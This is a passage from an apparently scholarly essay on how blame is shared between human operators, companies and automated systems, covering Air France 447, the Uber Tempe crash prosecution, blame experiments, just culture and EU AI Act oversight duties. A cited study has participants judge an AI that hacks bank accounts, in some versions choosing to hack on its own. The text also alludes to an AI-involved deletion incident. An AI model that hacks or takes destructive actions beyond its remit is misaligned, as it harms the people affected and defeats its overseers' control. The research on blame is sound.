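Her main aviation example is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to take control. One of them pulled the nose up, which made the aircraft stall. The nose rose so far that the computer rejected the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The manufacturer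 already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors on other aircraft. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion.

Elish traces part of this to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Regulators don't certify how well the pilot and autopilot work together, so when the handover goes badly, only the pilot can officially have failed. American regulations also make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flying the software does.

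She doesn't think every automated system has a moral crumple zone. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not see that the machine had malfunctioned, and investigators had months to find the fault before the accidents became widely known. People seem more likely to blame an operator when the accident is sudden and public, and when the operator apparently could have intervened.

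"Limited control" is hard to apply because control comes in degrees. The Air France pilots, for example, had working controls and enough height to recover. Elish is writing about how Americans perceive blame, and she accepts that holding people accountable can be reasonable. Her concept describes a pattern worth checking for, but it doesn't determine how much of the blame the operator deserved.

### The prosecution after Tempe

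Within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the operator, Rafaela Vasquez. Local prosecutors in Maricopa County had previously worked with Uber, so they passed the case to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. In a March 2019 letter, the Yavapai County Attorney (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company and sent the case back. Fortune (2019) reported that the Yavapai attorney wanted the police to investigate the operator further. The letter came eight months before the NTSB adopted its final report, which criticised the company.

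Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family. Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the Arizona State Law Journal. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023)).

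The case for homicide depended on whether an attentive driver would have avoided the crash. The police concluded that one would have, but Green, in *Death By Uber Part 2*, disputes their calculation. They found that a driver could see a pedestrian from 637 feet away. They reduced this to 143 feet, or 2.2 seconds at the car's speed, to allow for differences between drivers and for the test driver knowing that someone would be there. They expected an alert driver to react in 0.6 to 1.25 seconds. But they had put their test pedestrian in a place that Herzberg reached only when the car was much closer than 637 feet. The NTSB measured 350 feet. With the same reductions, that leaves about 79 feet and 1.2 seconds, so some alert drivers would have reacted too late.

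Green is one expert, and the NTSB still thought, based on its own measurements, that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. His criticism weakens the police's calculations more than their conclusion, but it does show how uncertain the link was between the operator's inattention and the death.

The plea avoided that problem because endangerment in Arizona means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury, even if no one is hurt. A conviction rests on what the operator did and the risk she took, which is a better basis for blame than the outcome. But a plea bargain is a compromise, so it can't show what a jury would have decided.

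The operator only partly fits Elish's description of a crumple zone. She had a steering wheel, a brake and a clear rule against using her phone, and she streamed a show anyway, so she deserved some blame under any of the tests discussed so far. But Uber had removed the second operator, switched off Volvo's emergency braking and seldom watched its recordings of operators. Elish's description does fit how the criminal law distributed the blame, since nobody at the company faced charges for these choices.

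### Experiments on blame

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) tested whether people generally react this way. In their first study, 786 Americans read about a car with a main driver and a backup, each of which could be a human or a machine. In one story, the backup wrongly steered into a pedestrian. In the other, the main driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the backup failed to step in. People rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility from 0 to 100.

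When only the backup made a mistake, it got most of the blame, whether human or machine. When both drivers made mistakes, people blamed the human about 17 points more than the machine. They also blamed a machine main driver less for the same mistake when its backup was a person (57 points) than when its backup was another machine (68 points).

The gap was again about 17 points in a second study, but it was 11 when the stories looked like newspaper articles and only 2.6 in a nationally representative sample of 2,000 people. Awad and colleagues warn that juries may be too lenient with carmakers. The effect seems real, but a gap of 2.6 points out of 100 is a weak basis for predicting verdicts.

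People can also blame the machine more. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked roughly 160 people to judge an AI that hacked bank accounts.

| What happened | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| The user told the AI to make money, and it chose to hack | 49.7 | 73.7 |
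| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49.4 | 73.2 |

The AI did the hacking in all three stories, so people's judgments depended on who had chosen to hack. In another experiment, adding the AI's developer to the story lowered people's ratings of the user as a cause but left their ratings of the AI unchanged. Blame therefore depends partly on who appears in the account, as it does when an investigator decides which actors to include in an AcciMap.

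A court can't make an AI pay, so Nguyen and colleagues studied how people redistribute blame they first assigned to an AI. They gave 199 Americans two stories each from a set of four, one of which resembles the PocketOS deletion. The participants divided fault among the victim, the user, the company deploying the AI and the AI, then did so again after learning that an AI can't legally be at fault. Of the 190 participants who passed the checks on both stories, 36% had initially given the AI some of the fault in at least one.

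Three participants initially divided responsibility for a leaked manuscript in the same way, assigning 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. They then redistributed the AI's share in very different ways.

| Participant | Victim | Deployer | User | Victim's compensation for a $100,000 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 55% | 35% | $90,000 |
| Second | 12% | 47% | 41% | $88,000 |
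| Third | 25% | 30% | 45% | $75,000 |

The last column assumes a rule that reduces compensation by the victim's share of the fault. Under the older rule of contributory negligence, a victim who is even slightly at fault gets nothing.

The first participant moved the AI's whole share to the company. The second kept the other three parties' shares in the same proportions, and the third moved blame towards the victim and the user. In 71 of the 97 responses that had blamed the AI, the victim or the user ended up with a noticeably larger share. By a stricter measure, which ignores increases that come from keeping the proportions the same, this happened in 26 of 95. The stricter figure is better evidence of a bias against users and victims, since increasing everyone's share proportionally is a natural response to removing one party. By either measure, blame first assigned to the AI can end up on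 the person it harmed.

The participants based blame on more than cause. They also answered yes-or-no questions about whether each party had an obligation to prevent the harm and was able to. Among parties they considered unintentional causes, those with more of these features got at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, against 58% if the shares of fault had been shuffled at random. This fits the systems view fairly well, because managers and designers often have both the duty and the power to prevent harm.

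### Just culture

Staff will report few mistakes if their organisation punishes every one, but excusing everything will keep people who endanger others in their jobs. A just culture is meant to avoid both problems. Many hospitals use a version associated with David Marx, an American engineer and lawyer, in which the response depends on the type of conduct.

| Conduct | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
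| Slip or other honest error | A nurse picks up the wrong one of two similar boxes | Support the nurse and change the packaging |
| Risky choice | A nurse stops reading labels because the short cut has always worked | Coach the nurse and remove the reason for the short cut |
| Recklessness | A nurse knowingly ignores a serious and unjustified risk | Discipline the nurse |

European aviation law has made a similar distinction since 2014. It protects staff from punishment for actions consistent with their training and experience, but not for gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts.

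The middle category causes the most trouble. Uber's operator broke a rule she knew, which looks reckless, but other operators had broken it too, so it might have been a risky choice that the job encouraged. Dekker asks who draws the line, which matters because the manager who classifies the conduct may also have set the staffing. Outcome bias can also lead people to put the same act in a worse category when someone dies. A panel that classified the conduct before learning the outcome would reduce that bias, though in a small hospital everybody may already know the outcome.

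Another criticism is that the scheme starts with the person closest to the accident and may never reach anyone else. The categories don't require this, since an investigator could also ask whether the decision to remove the second operator was an honest error, a risky choice or recklessness. Dekker prefers a restorative approach, which begins by asking who was hurt, what they need and who is obliged to meet that need. This gives more attention to victims and to the staff involved, but an employer must still decide what to do about the rare person who should not return to the job, and an employer's policy can't bind a prosecutor.

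### Systems language as an excuse

Companies can use a long list of causes to protect themselves. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010, BP published an analysis that described failures in several layers of defence. Dekker and colleagues report that critics saw it as an attempt to spread liability among the other firms that had worked on the well and the rig. Similarly, a manager who designed the rota can blame an accident on "the system".

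Describing accidents in terms of individual components can serve the same purpose. Kroll and colleagues recall that the car industry once promoted the view that reckless drivers caused crashes. In *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), the campaigner Ralph Nader argued that carmakers shared the responsibility. Awad and colleagues add that manufacturers largely escaped liability for injuries to a car's occupants until regulation established that cars should protect people in a crash. Kroll and colleagues see a modern equivalent in AI, where trying to make systems safer by improving the model or having users watch it can end up "laundering responsibility" to front-line developers and end users.

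Nader's argument shows how the systems view can widen responsibility. Drivers still had to drive carefully, but carmakers acquired duties too. To widen responsibility in this way, an investigation has to connect each condition to somebody who knew about it, had the power to change it and had a duty to do so. If it reports only "poor supervision", everyone can escape responsibility. A finding that "the head of operations did not have the recordings checked" gives a court or a board something to examine.

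The law can also hold an organisation responsible without finding one guilty manager. An employer is generally liable for harm that employees negligently cause in their work. Nguyen and colleagues describe a Pennsylvania case in which a jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two shares, and the 64% total exceeded the state's 60% threshold, above which one defendant can be made to pay the whole award. They suggest that treating an AI agent like an employee would stop a company from using its AI's autonomy as a defence. This is attractive where a company has replaced a worker with an agent, but it applies less easily where a customer misuses a general-purpose chatbot.

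### Duties under current law

American claims about AI still usually rest on negligence. Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions, however, divides fault between developers and deployers in certain discrimination cases. In the European Union, new rules on defective products cover software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

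Article 14 of the EU's AI Act focuses on prevention, requiring providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. For most uses of AI that identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

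The Act originally set these duties to begin in August 2026 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the two dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

The duties fall on organisations, not the overseer. Article 14 mainly addresses the provider, and Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. As written, this is the opposite of a moral crumple zone. The weak point is awareness, since trained doctors still followed wrong advice from a language model. A provider that only adds a warning about automation bias to the manual will probably change little.

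Overseers may also have a legal reason to defer to the AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in cases against a radiologist. In one case, where the radiologist missed a brain bleed, 56% sided with the patient when no AI was involved. That share fell to 50% if an AI had also missed the bleed, but rose to nearly 75% if the AI had found it. A radiologist who wants to avoid being sued might therefore accept an AI's warnings even when they look wrong. Information about the AI's errors can help the defence. When both had missed the bleed, the share siding with the patient fell from a half to a third if jurors learned how often the AI's negative results were wrong.

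Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, found similar protection for doctors who follow an AI. Participants read about a cancer patient who was harmed after chemotherapy. Among 1,202 Americans, a doctor who gave a non-standard dose on the AI's advice scored 5.16 out of 7 for reasonableness, compared with 4.74 for one who gave such a dose against the AI's advice. German doctors, whose colleagues advise the courts in such cases, also rated the doctor who followed the AI as more reasonable, but German laypeople rated the two about equally.

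How the radiologist works with the AI can also matter. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports on a later mock trial with nearly 300 jurors. When the radiologist had read the scan once and missed a brain bleed, 75% of jurors found the radiologist at fault, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it twice.
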